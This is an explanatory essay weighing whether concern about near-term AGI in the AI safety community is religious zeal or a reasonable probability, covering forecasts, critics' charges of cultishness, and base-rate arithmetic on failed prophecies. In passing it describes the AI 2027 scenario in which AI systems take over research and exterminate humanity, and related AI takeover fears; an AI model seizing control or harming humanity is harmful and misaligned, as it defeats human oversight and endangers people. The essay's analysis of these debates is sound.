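# Concern about near-term AGI in the AI safety community: religious zeal or reasonable probability?

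## Near-term AGI, probability and the people in the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that would match people at nearly all cognitive work. Some people who study the dangers of advanced AI think AGI could arrive within a few years and could go very badly, perhaps even causing human extinction. Critics say this belief resembles a religious prophecy more than a forecast. The usual reply is that even a low probability of AGI soon deserves attention because so much is at stake.

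The dispute intensified in the autumn of 2026. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought it likely that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed the field down by much. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI.

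Two months earlier, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, had attacked the ideas behind such warnings on Fox News. Much of the worry about AI grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Sankar called the movement "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult", according to Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026). In the same weeks, President Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*.

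### What would count as AGI

No agreed test marks the arrival of AGI, so a forecast is hard to interpret without knowing exactly what the forecaster was asked. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of published AI researchers in 2023, the answers varied greatly with the wording of the question. The median forecast for AI that could do every task better or more cheaply than humans was a 25% chance by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism. The researchers gave only a 20% chance that AI could automate all occupations by 2079.

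An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. Perhaps some respondents pictured jobs that people would keep for themselves whatever machines could do, such as the priesthood, or perhaps they did not think very hard. Whatever the reason, a change of wording moved the date by decades. The survey also produced a median estimate of 5% for AI being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. This is hard to reconcile with 25% for *every* task by about the same date, since those tasks include an AI researcher's. The researchers would probably name earlier years today, but that would not resolve the inconsistency.

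A definition of AGI can also be too strict in one way and too lax in another. Metaculus, a website that pools many forecasters' predictions, has a long-running AGI question with four conditions, one of which requires general robotic abilities. 80,000 Hours considers that condition too strict, because robotics lags behind and a system with no body could still do most remote office work. It also finds the question too lax, because a system could meet all four conditions without being able to carry out long projects or produce new scientific insights.

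The 2027 date in the AI Futures Project's forecast is for a superhuman AI researcher, which covers only one line of work. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% probability that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a higher bar than AGI in the ordinary sense. That probability is still startling, but anyone who takes 2027 as the year they confidently expect AGI has misread the forecast.

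### Credences, timelines and the early tail

A credence is a degree of belief written as a probability between 0 and 1, so somebody who is 70% confident of rain has a credence of 0.7 in rain. People want to know when AGI will come as well as whether it will, so forecasters divide their credence among future years. The field calls the resulting probability distribution a timeline. A person with "short timelines" puts much of the probability on the next few years. In this dispute, "near-term" usually means within about ten years.

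A hypothetical forecaster writing in late 2026 might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 10% chance of never arriving. The remaining 40% is the chance that it arrives after 2045.

She gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 (her early tail) and a 50% chance by 2045 (her median). If she spreads the probability between those years evenly, each year carries about 2.7 percentage points, and her chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 26%. A journalist could truthfully write either that she does not expect AGI for almost twenty years or that she sees a one-in-four chance of it within ten. The researchers in Grace's survey gave similar answers, with a median of 2047 and a quarter of the probability before the mid-2030s.

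Much of the argument about AGI confuses a small chance that it will come early with a forecast that it probably will. The case for taking the small chance seriously does not depend on AGI being likely before 2040, so a forecaster who makes that case can agree with a critic who says it probably will not come by then. Someone whose median forecast is 2027 is making a much stronger claim, and cannot defend it by pointing out that small probabilities matter too.

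The word "expect" can also mislead, because it may refer to the single most likely year for AGI (the mode) or the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing (the median). In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of its endings, exterminate humanity. The psychologist and sceptic Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that 2027 was the authors' modal year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The two can differ because arrival dates cannot fall before today but can stretch far into the future. The modal year may therefore come well before the median, and might carry only a modest share of the total probability. The scenario's title used the modal year, and many readers took it for the date by which the authors thought AGI would probably exist.

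### Three separate questions

Knowing how likely AGI is to arrive soon would not settle how likely catastrophe is if it arrives.

Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, made the second kind of claim in an interview for TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). He said that using current methods and understanding to build superintelligence, AI far smarter than all humans, would be catastrophic. He gave no date, and the grounds for judging his claim would be the same if superintelligence were a century away. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagrees. He considers the danger of an AI takeover overblown and worries more about concentrated control of the technology. Someone could agree with LeCun about this and still expect AGI in five years.

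Some arguments that seem to be about timing don't establish when AGI will arrive. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander reasons that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more intelligent than the last, that the next ones will be too, and that at some point they will pass human intelligence. "At some point" could mean 2028 or 2090. Supporting a near-term date also requires evidence about the speed of progress.

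The two probabilities combine by multiplication. If only AI at the level of AGI could cause the catastrophe in question, then for any year *T*:

P(catastrophe by *T*) = P(AGI by *T*) × P(catastrophe by *T*, given AGI by *T*)

If the invented forecaster thinks there is a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2030 given that AGI arrives by then, her overall probability of catastrophe by 2030 is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The formula can also be used in reverse to work out what a public figure must believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment at Anthropic (the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), wrote in 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). A product of two probabilities cannot be larger than either of them, so on the same assumption Hubinger must put more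 than 10% on AGI within the decade and more than 10% on disaster following from it. If he put the second at 20%, he would have to think AGI within ten years more likely than not.

Numbers of this sort often appear side by side even when they cover different events and periods. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher whom Wennerberg quotes, gave "maybe 20%" for AI misalignment wrecking ordinary life within a year, whether through war, released bioweapons, death or enslavement. Alexander's estimate of human extinction through AI, between one in five and one in three by Pinker's account, has no date attached. It would therefore be a mistake to use these figures to rank the three men by pessimism.

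The remaining question is how people hold these beliefs and what they do because of them. This is where the critics use religious language. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* describes a small group that believes in the imminent arrival of superintelligence "with a certainty and devotion resembling religion". Wennerberg, who writes as an outsider and accepts that the researchers are sincere, has almost the opposite complaint, that they do not sound nearly as frightened as their own numbers would warrant. He writes that Hubinger reports the possible end of the species in the tone of a fun fact and that Shlegeris buries it under dry qualifiers. Both complaints are about manner, and neither bears directly on whether 10% or 20% is the right figure.

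Zeal is a way of holding a belief. It shows in devotion, eagerness to convert others, and how far people organise their lives around the belief. A probability is part of what somebody believes, and the evidence may or may not support it. The historian Thomas Moynihan, in Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, remarks that people often use "secular religion" as an insult "imputing irrational zeal". That phrase contains two accusations, one about how people hold a belief and one about their grounds for it. Proving that someone is zealous does not prove that their belief is irrational. In ordinary life, people hold both well-founded and poorly founded beliefs, with or without zeal.

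| | The evidence supports the belief | The evidence does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **People hold it fervently** | Ignaz Semmelweis's campaign for hand-washing in maternity wards in the mid-nineteenth century | The campaign against the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as a cause of autism |
| **People hold it calmly** | An actuary's estimate of how many policyholders will die next year | The routine confidence of eighteenth-century physicians in bloodletting as a cure for fever |

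Semmelweis wrote open letters calling fellow obstetricians murderers, but he also had figures showing that deaths at his Vienna clinic fell steeply after he made doctors wash their hands in chlorinated lime. His colleagues could have examined the figures and ignored his temper. The physicians who practised bloodletting were composed and respectable, yet they were wrong for generations, which is a reason to doubt that a measured tone shows good judgement.

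People's manner matters only when an outsider cannot check their reasons and has to rely on their testimony. If a group drives out doubters, or its members mostly repeat one another, then agreement among a hundred of them is little stronger evidence than one member's opinion. Zeal of that kind makes their testimony less reliable, but it does not make the event they predict less likely, and someone who can examine the evidence directly does not need to judge the character of the people presenting it. "Certainty" is also a more specific charge than "devotion". A person who gives a probability of 20% has not claimed certainty, so a critic who makes that charge has to base it on something other than the stated number.

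### The AI safety community

These charges are aimed at the AI safety community, the researchers, nonprofits, company teams and forum writers whose main worry is severe harm from advanced AI. The name suggests something broader, but Mother Jones observed in November 2026 that the term "AI safety" has come close to being monopolised by a circle of nonprofits that mainly fear existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future.

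Many early members of the AI safety community came from two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better about large questions. Effective altruism developed alongside rationalism. People in both movements were debating the risks of AI long before newspapers covered the subject, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026).

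The concern moved from the forums into the companies that build the technology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has credited Yudkowsky with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Researchers who thought OpenAI was too careless about safety, many with ties to effective altruism, later left to found Anthropic. Anthropic's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whom The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counts among the movement's most influential donors. So some of the people most afraid of AGI have worked on, funded or helped inspire the effort to build it.

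People also move from the companies to the institutes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, used to do governance research at OpenAI. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team in 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The two groups are connected in other ways too. Ajeya Cotra of METR is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, and four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to produce the report that most changed the AI Futures Project's forecast dates. These ties give outsiders some reason not to count several alarms from this circle in the same fortnight as independent assessments of the evidence.

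Members of the community nevertheless disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it could happen. Yudkowsky argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI, which puts the conditional risk close to 1, far above Alexander's figures. Christiano said in November 2026 that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones described fears that immediate as an outlier even within the community, where most people think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

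They also disagree about what to do. Some take jobs at Anthropic because they want careful people to control the most dangerous technology, and others regard Anthropic as part of the danger. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer who has friends at the company, told Religion News Service about regularly going to parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct".

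## What critics mean when they call the concern religious

Critics who call fear of AI a religion seldom say which feature of religion they mean. Sankar called effective altruism a cult and, Townhall reported, told Fox News that the warnings were "prophecies" with no basis in technical reality. Other critics add that people believe in the danger because the belief gives them something to live for. The charge therefore contains at least four claims, which someone could accept or reject separately and which need different kinds of evidence.

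| Claim | What would show it to be true |
|---|---|
| **Doctrine:** the beliefs resemble religious teaching about the end times, a godlike being and salvation | A close match between what members believe and what a religion teaches, including the parts a critic did not pick out for the purpose |
| **Organisation:** the community works like a church or a sect | Leaders whose word settles disputes, shared rituals, and penalties for members who dissent or leave |
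| **Evidence:** members hold the beliefs in spite of the evidence | Beliefs that stay put when the facts go against them, or members who cannot name anything that would change their minds |
| **Need:** members believe because belief gives them meaning and belonging | Signs that people took up the belief to meet that need, and would drop it if something else met it |

Only the evidence claim bears directly on whether AGI is near.

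### End times, a godlike machine and salvation

Years before AI safety was a public controversy, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular science books about robots and AI in detail with early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism, the expectation that a single decisive transformation will soon end the present order. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three elements of apocalypticism in these books. Religious believers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected human beings to change so that they could live there in purified bodies. The science writers resented the limits of the body, looked forward to a virtual world of intelligent machines, and expected people to become immortal by copying their minds into computers.

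Geraci had enthusiasts in mind. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would far outstrip people within a few decades and that people would upload their minds to keep up, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous. A safety researcher who expects AI to exterminate humanity fits Geraci's description much less well, because she foresees no heavenly world or purified body and mostly wants the present world to carry on. Others in the community fit it closely because they do foresee a kind of heaven. Brennan told Religion News Service that many safety advocates think AI will be able either to kill everyone or to build a vast habitat around the sun where people live as immortals, free of scarcity.

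In a talk in Zagreb, which he published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski called the beliefs of people who feared AI "Religion 2.0". He argued that people who could not believe in God could imagine building one. The AI in their scenarios knows everything and can do anything, and it is either benevolent or the Devil, depending on how well the programmers did their work. Believers, he said, must act at once because the world is at stake, and they need money. Cegłowski counted four routes to immortality in the literature, including a superintelligence that reconstructs the dead from other people's memories. A decade later, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk to new readers.

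Cegłowski overstates how capable a machine must be to pose a danger. It would only have to be a good deal better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. It would not have to be omniscient, just as an army does not have to be omnipotent to conquer a weaker country.

In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru extended the criticism to seven overlapping movements, which they called TESCREAL after their initials: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward, in various ways, to technology that remakes human beings, and longtermism makes the far future a key moral priority. Torres told Religion News Service that the movements promise immortality, an end to suffering and a heaven in outer space. Torres also compares the singularity, the moment when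 AI surpasses human intelligence, to the Rapture, and the hope of being frozen and later revived to a belief in resurrection.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, objected that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores strands of AI's history that do not fit it. A critic who treats the seven movements as one can also combine immortality from transhumanism with the end of the world from longtermism, producing a complete religion that few individuals hold. For example, an effective altruist can worry about AI without expecting to live forever.

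Even if concern about AI closely resembles religious belief, that doesn't change how dangerous AI is. In a debate covered by The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026), Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, compared the singularity, in which superintelligence carries the chosen out of this world, to the Rapture, in which God does. She added that stories of extinction often include a new world that emerges afterward. But she said her subject was how people describe the risks, not whether AI is dangerous. Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, replied that politicians had ignored warnings about AI for a decade and that an apocalyptic tone was no reason to keep ignoring them.

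Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, draws the conclusion that Singler avoided. He argues that the prophecies are no different from those of the past, and infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". That does not follow, because a warning can resemble an old story and still be true. People have told flood stories for thousands of years, so a hydrologist who warns a town about its river will sound a little like Genesis, but the town council should still check the river gauge.

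Marc Andreessen's comparison shows how easily a critic can make concern about AI look religious, because much of the resemblance comes from his own insertions. In a 2023 essay praising AI, published by a16z, the venture-capital firm he co-founded, he copied Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and added references to AI in square brackets. Millenarians believe in a coming transformation of society, which he identified as the arrival of AI. They think only dramatic events can change the world, and he added bans on AI and airstrikes on data centres as examples. He described the "purified world" that follows the upheaval as one with AI bans. But the people he describes want those events in order to stop the transformation, whereas medieval millenarians prayed for it to come.

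A Christian writer for The Blaze (2026) took the comparison literally and accused the movement of preaching "a theology of divinely malevolent machines". The writer argued that any monotheist must reject this theology because no evil god can exist, even if mortals try to build one. But the argument doesn't rule out a machine that destroys humanity without being a god. The writer concedes that some of those who worry expect AI to do this by accident, through indifference.

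### Prophets, apostles and sects

Andreessen also made the claim about organisation. He wrote for a16z that AI risk had become a cult, and he placed it in a line of Californian cults that includes the Manson Family and Heaven's Gate. He mentioned wealthy donors and people who had whipped themselves into a frenzy, but he did not describe a leader whom members must obey or a penalty for leaving. He presented the claim as obvious to everyone in the Bay Area. In April 2026, after an attack on Altman's home, he posted about the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" with a photograph of Charles Manson.

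Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, casts Yudkowsky as a prophet with apostles and his Harry Potter fan fiction as the gospel. Yudkowsky used the 660,000-word story to spread his ideas about reasoning. According to the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at team meetings, which a critic could call a ritual. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, also writes that the investor Peter Thiel is said to have warned Altman over dinner in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company" to believe in the danger.

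Yudkowsky has influence but little authority. He wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, yet many engineers who grew up reading him now work for the companies trying to build it, so his following does not much resemble a sect. Early psychoanalysis resembled one more closely. Freud's inner circle formed a secret committee to guard his doctrine, and Alfred Adler had to leave the Vienna society after he dissented. Duncan also accuses the rationalist community of incubating abusive experiments. Proof of coercion would support the claim that the community is organised like a sect far better than religious nicknames do.

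### Belief against the evidence

Sankar complained that the movement has foretold the end of humanity "since the early 2000s, since before AI was a thing". He has the history wrong. As Heaven recounts in MIT Technology Review, Alan Turing said in a 1951 radio broadcast that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them "to take control". John McCarthy and his colleagues were applying for money to study "artificial intelligence" by 1955. An early start is also weak evidence that the concern is religious, because people who worried about AI in 2003 may have been in the grip of an ideology or may have foreseen a real danger.

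Andreessen asked better questions about what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. The answers depend on the belief. A forecast of AGI by 2030 can be tested by waiting until then. But nobody can safely build superintelligence to find out whether it would kill everyone, so anyone who wants evidence has to study weaker systems and ask how far their behaviour carries over. Cegłowski had made a similar complaint when he called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but out of reach of experiment. He added "given our current technology", so his complaint was about the technology of 2016.

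Heaven's essay makes the fullest case for this claim, although he criticizes all belief in AGI, whether hopeful or fearful. He compares the belief to a conspiracy theory, which he says needs a scheme flexible enough to survive disappointment, a hidden truth for believers to uncover, and a hope of salvation. His best example of flexibility is from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many enthusiasts, who pushed back their predicted dates for AGI instead of concluding that it might be unattainable. "Maybe they're right", he adds, or maybe people select the evidence that suits them.

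Jeremy Cohen, a scholar of conspiracy thinking whom Heaven interviewed, offered a comparison from his fieldwork with People Unlimited, an Arizona group whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, the others kept their belief despite the evidence by deciding that the dead must have done something wrong. The AGI believers, by contrast, lowered their probability of an early arrival after GPT-5 disappointed them. That was the right direction, though Heaven could fairly reply that they should have lowered it much further. Neither side can settle this without knowing the believers' probabilities before and after the release.

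Heaven suggested to David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, that AGI sounded like an article of faith. Krueger "scoffed" and said that this was backwards, because the sceptics keep denying the obvious. He also admitted that nobody knows for sure. His retort is good rhetoric, but a sceptic can doubt that AGI is near without relying on faith.

Geraci examined the grounds for these predictions more closely than most critics did. In *Engineering Prophecies*, he wrote that the link with religious prophecy does "call into question the likelihood" of transcendent machines, but he granted that Moravec and Kurzweil had something ancient visionaries lacked, a measurable record of technical progress. He objected to their use of that record for reasons unrelated to religion, namely that extrapolating a trend cannot predict surprises, that materials and money run out, and that no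 exponential growth lasts forever.

### Something to live for

Torres is the best witness for the claim about need. They grew up in an evangelical church, left it, and took up transhumanism, which filled what they have called "a religion-shaped hole". They wrote alongside some of the movement's leading figures in the early 2010s and now describe themself as an "ardent apostate". This is a first-hand account from one person who knew what their belief about technology was replacing.

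Other critics guess from outside at why people hold the concern. Andreessen suggested that cults give alienated people a home, and he suspected some of the researchers of vanity. He cited John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at Edinburgh, told Heaven that giving birth to machine gods is "very flattering to the ego". She also thinks AGI attracts people who have lost hope in other ways of improving their lives. Cegłowski worried that a young developer who believes trillions of future lives depend on AI will find it irrational to work on malaria or poverty.

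None of this is evidence of how most members came to believe. That would require following people before and after they joined, and comparing them with people who heard the same arguments and rejected them. Comfort is also hard to defend as a motive, because expecting to die within ten years is not comforting, even if the belief brings purpose and company. Disbelief can be comforting too. A person who thinks AI will change very little can keep her career plans and her pension, and nobody concludes from this that she is wrong.

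### Nuclear disarmament and climate activism by the same measure

Whether any of this makes the concern a religion depends partly on the definition of religion. Substantive definitions are based on the content of belief. In 1871, for example, the anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion as essentially belief in spiritual beings. Functional definitions are based on what beliefs and practices do for people, such as giving them meaning, binding them into a community and marking the year with rituals, so they can include football, which Tylor's definition excludes.

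The charge mostly fails on a substantive definition of religion, because a computer obeys the laws of physics and nobody in the AI safety community has to believe in spirits to fear one. Cegłowski saw this gap, so he wrote that believers imagine an entity "functionally identical with God". Most of the critics are relying on a functional definition, and functional definitions can cover a great deal. The sociologist Kelly Joyce, for example, told MIT Technology Review that belief in technology is itself a religion, which would make most phone owners religious.

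Two older movements show how broad a functional definition of religion is. From 1958, supporters of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament marched every Easter between London and the weapons establishment at Aldermaston, with songs, badges and many clergy. They feared that the world could end in an afternoon, and some found their closest friends and main purpose in life through the cause. Climate activists warn of a point of no return, some give up flying as a penance, and for several years they rallied behind Greta Thunberg, a teenager who rebuked world leaders. A critic looking for doctrine, organisation and need could find all three in both movements at least as easily as in AI safety.

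The evidence for nuclear and climate danger did not depend on how activists behaved. The United States had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs before anyone marched to Aldermaston, and thermometers around the world show warming. Some members of both movements went beyond the evidence. There were campaigners who were sure of nuclear war within a few years, and activists who expected climate change to cause human extinction within their own lifetimes. Their mistakes did not make the warheads or the warming any less real. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places fear of AI in the same series as fears of nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming. It suggests that such fears may spread in a similar way, but acknowledges that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately.

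If critics also call climate activism a religion, as some do, the word no longer counts against anyone's forecast. Critics could better reply that AI differs from both older cases, because hydrogen bombs existed and the planet was already warming, whereas AGI, as Vallor points out, does not exist. A closer parallel might be 1939, when physicists warned President Roosevelt about an atomic bomb that nobody yet knew how to make. They were right, unlike many others who have warned about unbuilt machines, because their physics was better.

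### The other camp's creed

Andreessen called his opponents a cult in June 2023. In October he published a manifesto that uses the words "we believe" 113 times, by the political scientist Henry Farrell's count. Farrell's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, first published in The Economist in 2023, calls the manifesto "a Nicene creed for the cult of progress". The manifesto includes a list of patron saints. The first is an online persona of a former Google engineer who claims to have founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. The movement's supporters call it a "meta-religion".

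Farrell described the dispute between accelerationists and safety advocates as a religious schism. He traced both sides' picture of the future to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would probably create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that ordinary human history would then end. Kurzweil read this prediction hopefully and Yudkowsky fearfully. Farrell's main complaint was that the dispute drew attention away from questions about communities and power. The organisers of Britain's 2023 AI summit pushed those questions out to a fringe event while the two sects fought over whether engineers were gods or Frankensteins. In a 2025 Lawfare review of a book by Adam Becker, he returned to the shared vision, writing that some people hoped humanity would use the stars as resources while others feared that an AI would use humanity that way.

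Writers in 2026 have found the same religious tone in optimistic forecasts. In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Kahn (2026) first considered Elon Musk's prediction that money will not matter in 2036 as economics. He then decided that he was listening to a preacher describe a world in which the lion lies down with the lamb.

How alike the two camps are is disputed. Torres regards them as one family that wants to colonise space and differs only over timing, and Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, compares them to denominations. Brennan concedes some overlap, and some of the dislike that goes with it ("The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran"), but thinks it dishonest to lump Andreessen in with the rationalists. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect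 it to end the world or remake it. Both camps have a taste for creeds, but this is still a large disagreement about facts.

If both camps have a faith, calling either one religious does not help anyone choose between them. Critics who use the word also do not all think the danger is imaginary. Torres, who has done more than almost anyone to portray these ideas as a religion, believes that trying to realise them would end in human extinction.

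### Believers or salesmen

People often mix the religious charge with the charge that talk of doom is advertising for the AI industry. A product that might destroy the world sounds powerful, which appeals to investors. Critics who call the concern religious assume that the people voicing it are sincere, while those who call it advertising suggest that they may not be.

The charge that AI warnings are advertising resurfaced in September 2026, when a young researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and announced that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, but some people decided that it was. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, saw their suspicion as a sign of how little the public trusts the industry. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*,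 asked why companies that expect extinction do not switch their systems off, and concluded that the warnings hide a reactionary political project.

The science writer Philip Ball made a subtler case that October in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues that the industry imposed the story of extinction on the public by cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding. He adds that the technology companies have been so successful that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". If they do, they are no longer insincere, and Ball's charge is about where the belief came from and whom it benefits. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* also concerns effects more than motives. It observes that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along, which could be true even if they were entirely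 sincere.

Andreessen made both charges. He borrowed a distinction from the study of Prohibition between Baptists, who wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it wicked, and bootleggers, who stood to profit from the ban. In his view, some people who warn about AI are true believers, and others want a salary or rules that will keep out competitors. A movement can contain both kinds of people, but a critic who wants to explain one person's warning has to choose between the charges or show that the person both believes the warning and profits from it.

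If the fear were only a sales pitch, executives should sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon reported that senior people instead choose sensible phrases for the press and express their fear in private. He is only one witness, and a partisan one, but he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The sales explanation also fits Yudkowsky poorly, since he wants nobody to build the product. It fits companies' predicted dates for AGI better. A senior AI executive told MIT Technology Review that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because the company could not recruit from top trading firms if it were any further off.

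Ball says the real answer to the warnings concerns their framing rather than their numbers. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire that Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk was "not unreasonable", she could only say "Wow". The history Ball tells may explain her reaction. She could have asked Hinton why he thought so, and his answer would have been more useful than anything critics can infer from the way he tells the story.

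## Whether a history of failed prophecies counts against this one

People have predicted the end of the world many times, and the world is still here. Some sceptics think this record is reason enough to discount warnings about AGI, without studying the technology. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many groups have predicted that the world would soon end or change completely.
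2. All of them were wrong.
3. The prediction about AGI resembles theirs.
4. It therefore deserves very little credence.

Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, put this argument to effective altruists on their forum. He imagined a stranger who announces that God is coming, perhaps in 20 years or perhaps in 200, bringing heaven on earth if humanity prepares and death or worse if it does not. Briggs thought most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety had the same form, and he gave such arguments almost no weight because of their poor record. Agreement among experts inside the community would do little to persuade him, since insiders endorsed the earlier prophecies too.

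The argument's premises could all be true and its conclusion false, because the first true prophecy would also follow a long run of false ones. The argument is therefore probabilistic, and its strength depends on how closely this prophecy resembles the failed ones and how strongly that resemblance suggests it will fail too.

Thelot describes the resemblance in the most detail, as a pattern of six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, mass unemployment is the time of trials, and the researchers who make superintelligence safe are the rescuers. The AI version fits well partly because the pattern is loose. In Thelot's account, the rescue can even be scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, and NASA practised something close to that in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid.

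### What a belief's origin can show

Calling a belief false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring shape of benzene while dozing in front of a fire and picturing a snake with its tail in its mouth, and later experiments bore him out. The fear of AGI could likewise be correct even if it descends from the Book of Revelation.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an undergraduate essay on the same forum, argues that descent from religious ideas still matters. Its author, a student of philosophy and religious studies, was 95% confident that predictions of an AI apocalypse parallel religious narratives and that this should lower their credibility at least somewhat. The author was unsure how much, and most of the disagreement is over that question.

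A belief's origin is evidence when we can learn from it how the belief spreads. Suppose a frightening idea would catch on in some community 60% of the time if it were true and 50% of the time if it were false. Its popularity then favours its truth by only six to five, so an outsider learns almost nothing from the number of believers. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, an insider's account of the AI safety community, describes a way this could happen. Whether or not AI was dangerous, people in emotional pain would see the whole world as horrifying and find others who agree, which would soothe them a little but never enough.

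Deference is another, more ordinary mechanism. One commenter on Briggs's post had asked many effective altruists why they thought AI was so dangerous, and found that one of the first answers was often that a lot of smart people were worried.

But all of this only removes a reason for believing. If a belief would spread equally well whether true or false, its popularity is not evidence for or against it, and its probability still depends on the other evidence.

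The resemblance between AI warnings and messiah stories may also come from the people giving the warnings. In the discussion under *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, an essay written in reply to him, Briggs described one response to his argument as underrated, namely that AI might pose a real danger so strange that people can explain it only through the messiah stories they already know. He still finds the match "at minimum an exceptional coincidence". If the response is right, the match is not a coincidence but a product of those people's culture, and we can learn very little about AI from it.

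### The arithmetic of 200 failures

Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse. Taking the number as 200, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession turns the record into a probability. After *n* trials with *s* successes, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that, before the first trial, every possible success rate was equally likely. After 200 trials with no successes, it gives the next trial a 1/202 chance of success, or about 0.5%. The estimate never reaches zero, however many trials fail.

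That is the probability when we know only that the prophecy belongs on the list. Suppose we also have specific evidence for this one that is 20 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by 20, from 1:201 to 20:201, which is a probability of 20/221, or about 9%.

The failed prophecies do count against this claim. Evidence strong enough to raise an even bet to 95% would raise this claim only to about 9%. The evidence would have to favour the claim by 201 to 1 to bring it to 50%, and at 1,000 to 1 the probability would reach 83%. Two people could agree about every failed prophet and still differ by more than 80 percentage points if one thought the specific evidence worthless and the other thought it overwhelming. Citing more failed dates would do little to settle their argument, since doubling the list from 200 to 400 would lower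 the 9% only to about 5%.

A commenter on Briggs's post made the same point with a parable. Suppose the stranger could show that praying to the approaching god works, that anyone can learn to do it, that companies have made billions from industrialised prayer, and that the prayers grow more effective every year. His listener should then take him seriously, even if earlier strangers were wrong. The measured progress of AI systems is evidence of this kind, and religious history has no bearing on how strong it is. However, while prayers that work are good evidence that the god exists and is getting closer, they don't show that he will kill everyone who is unprepared.

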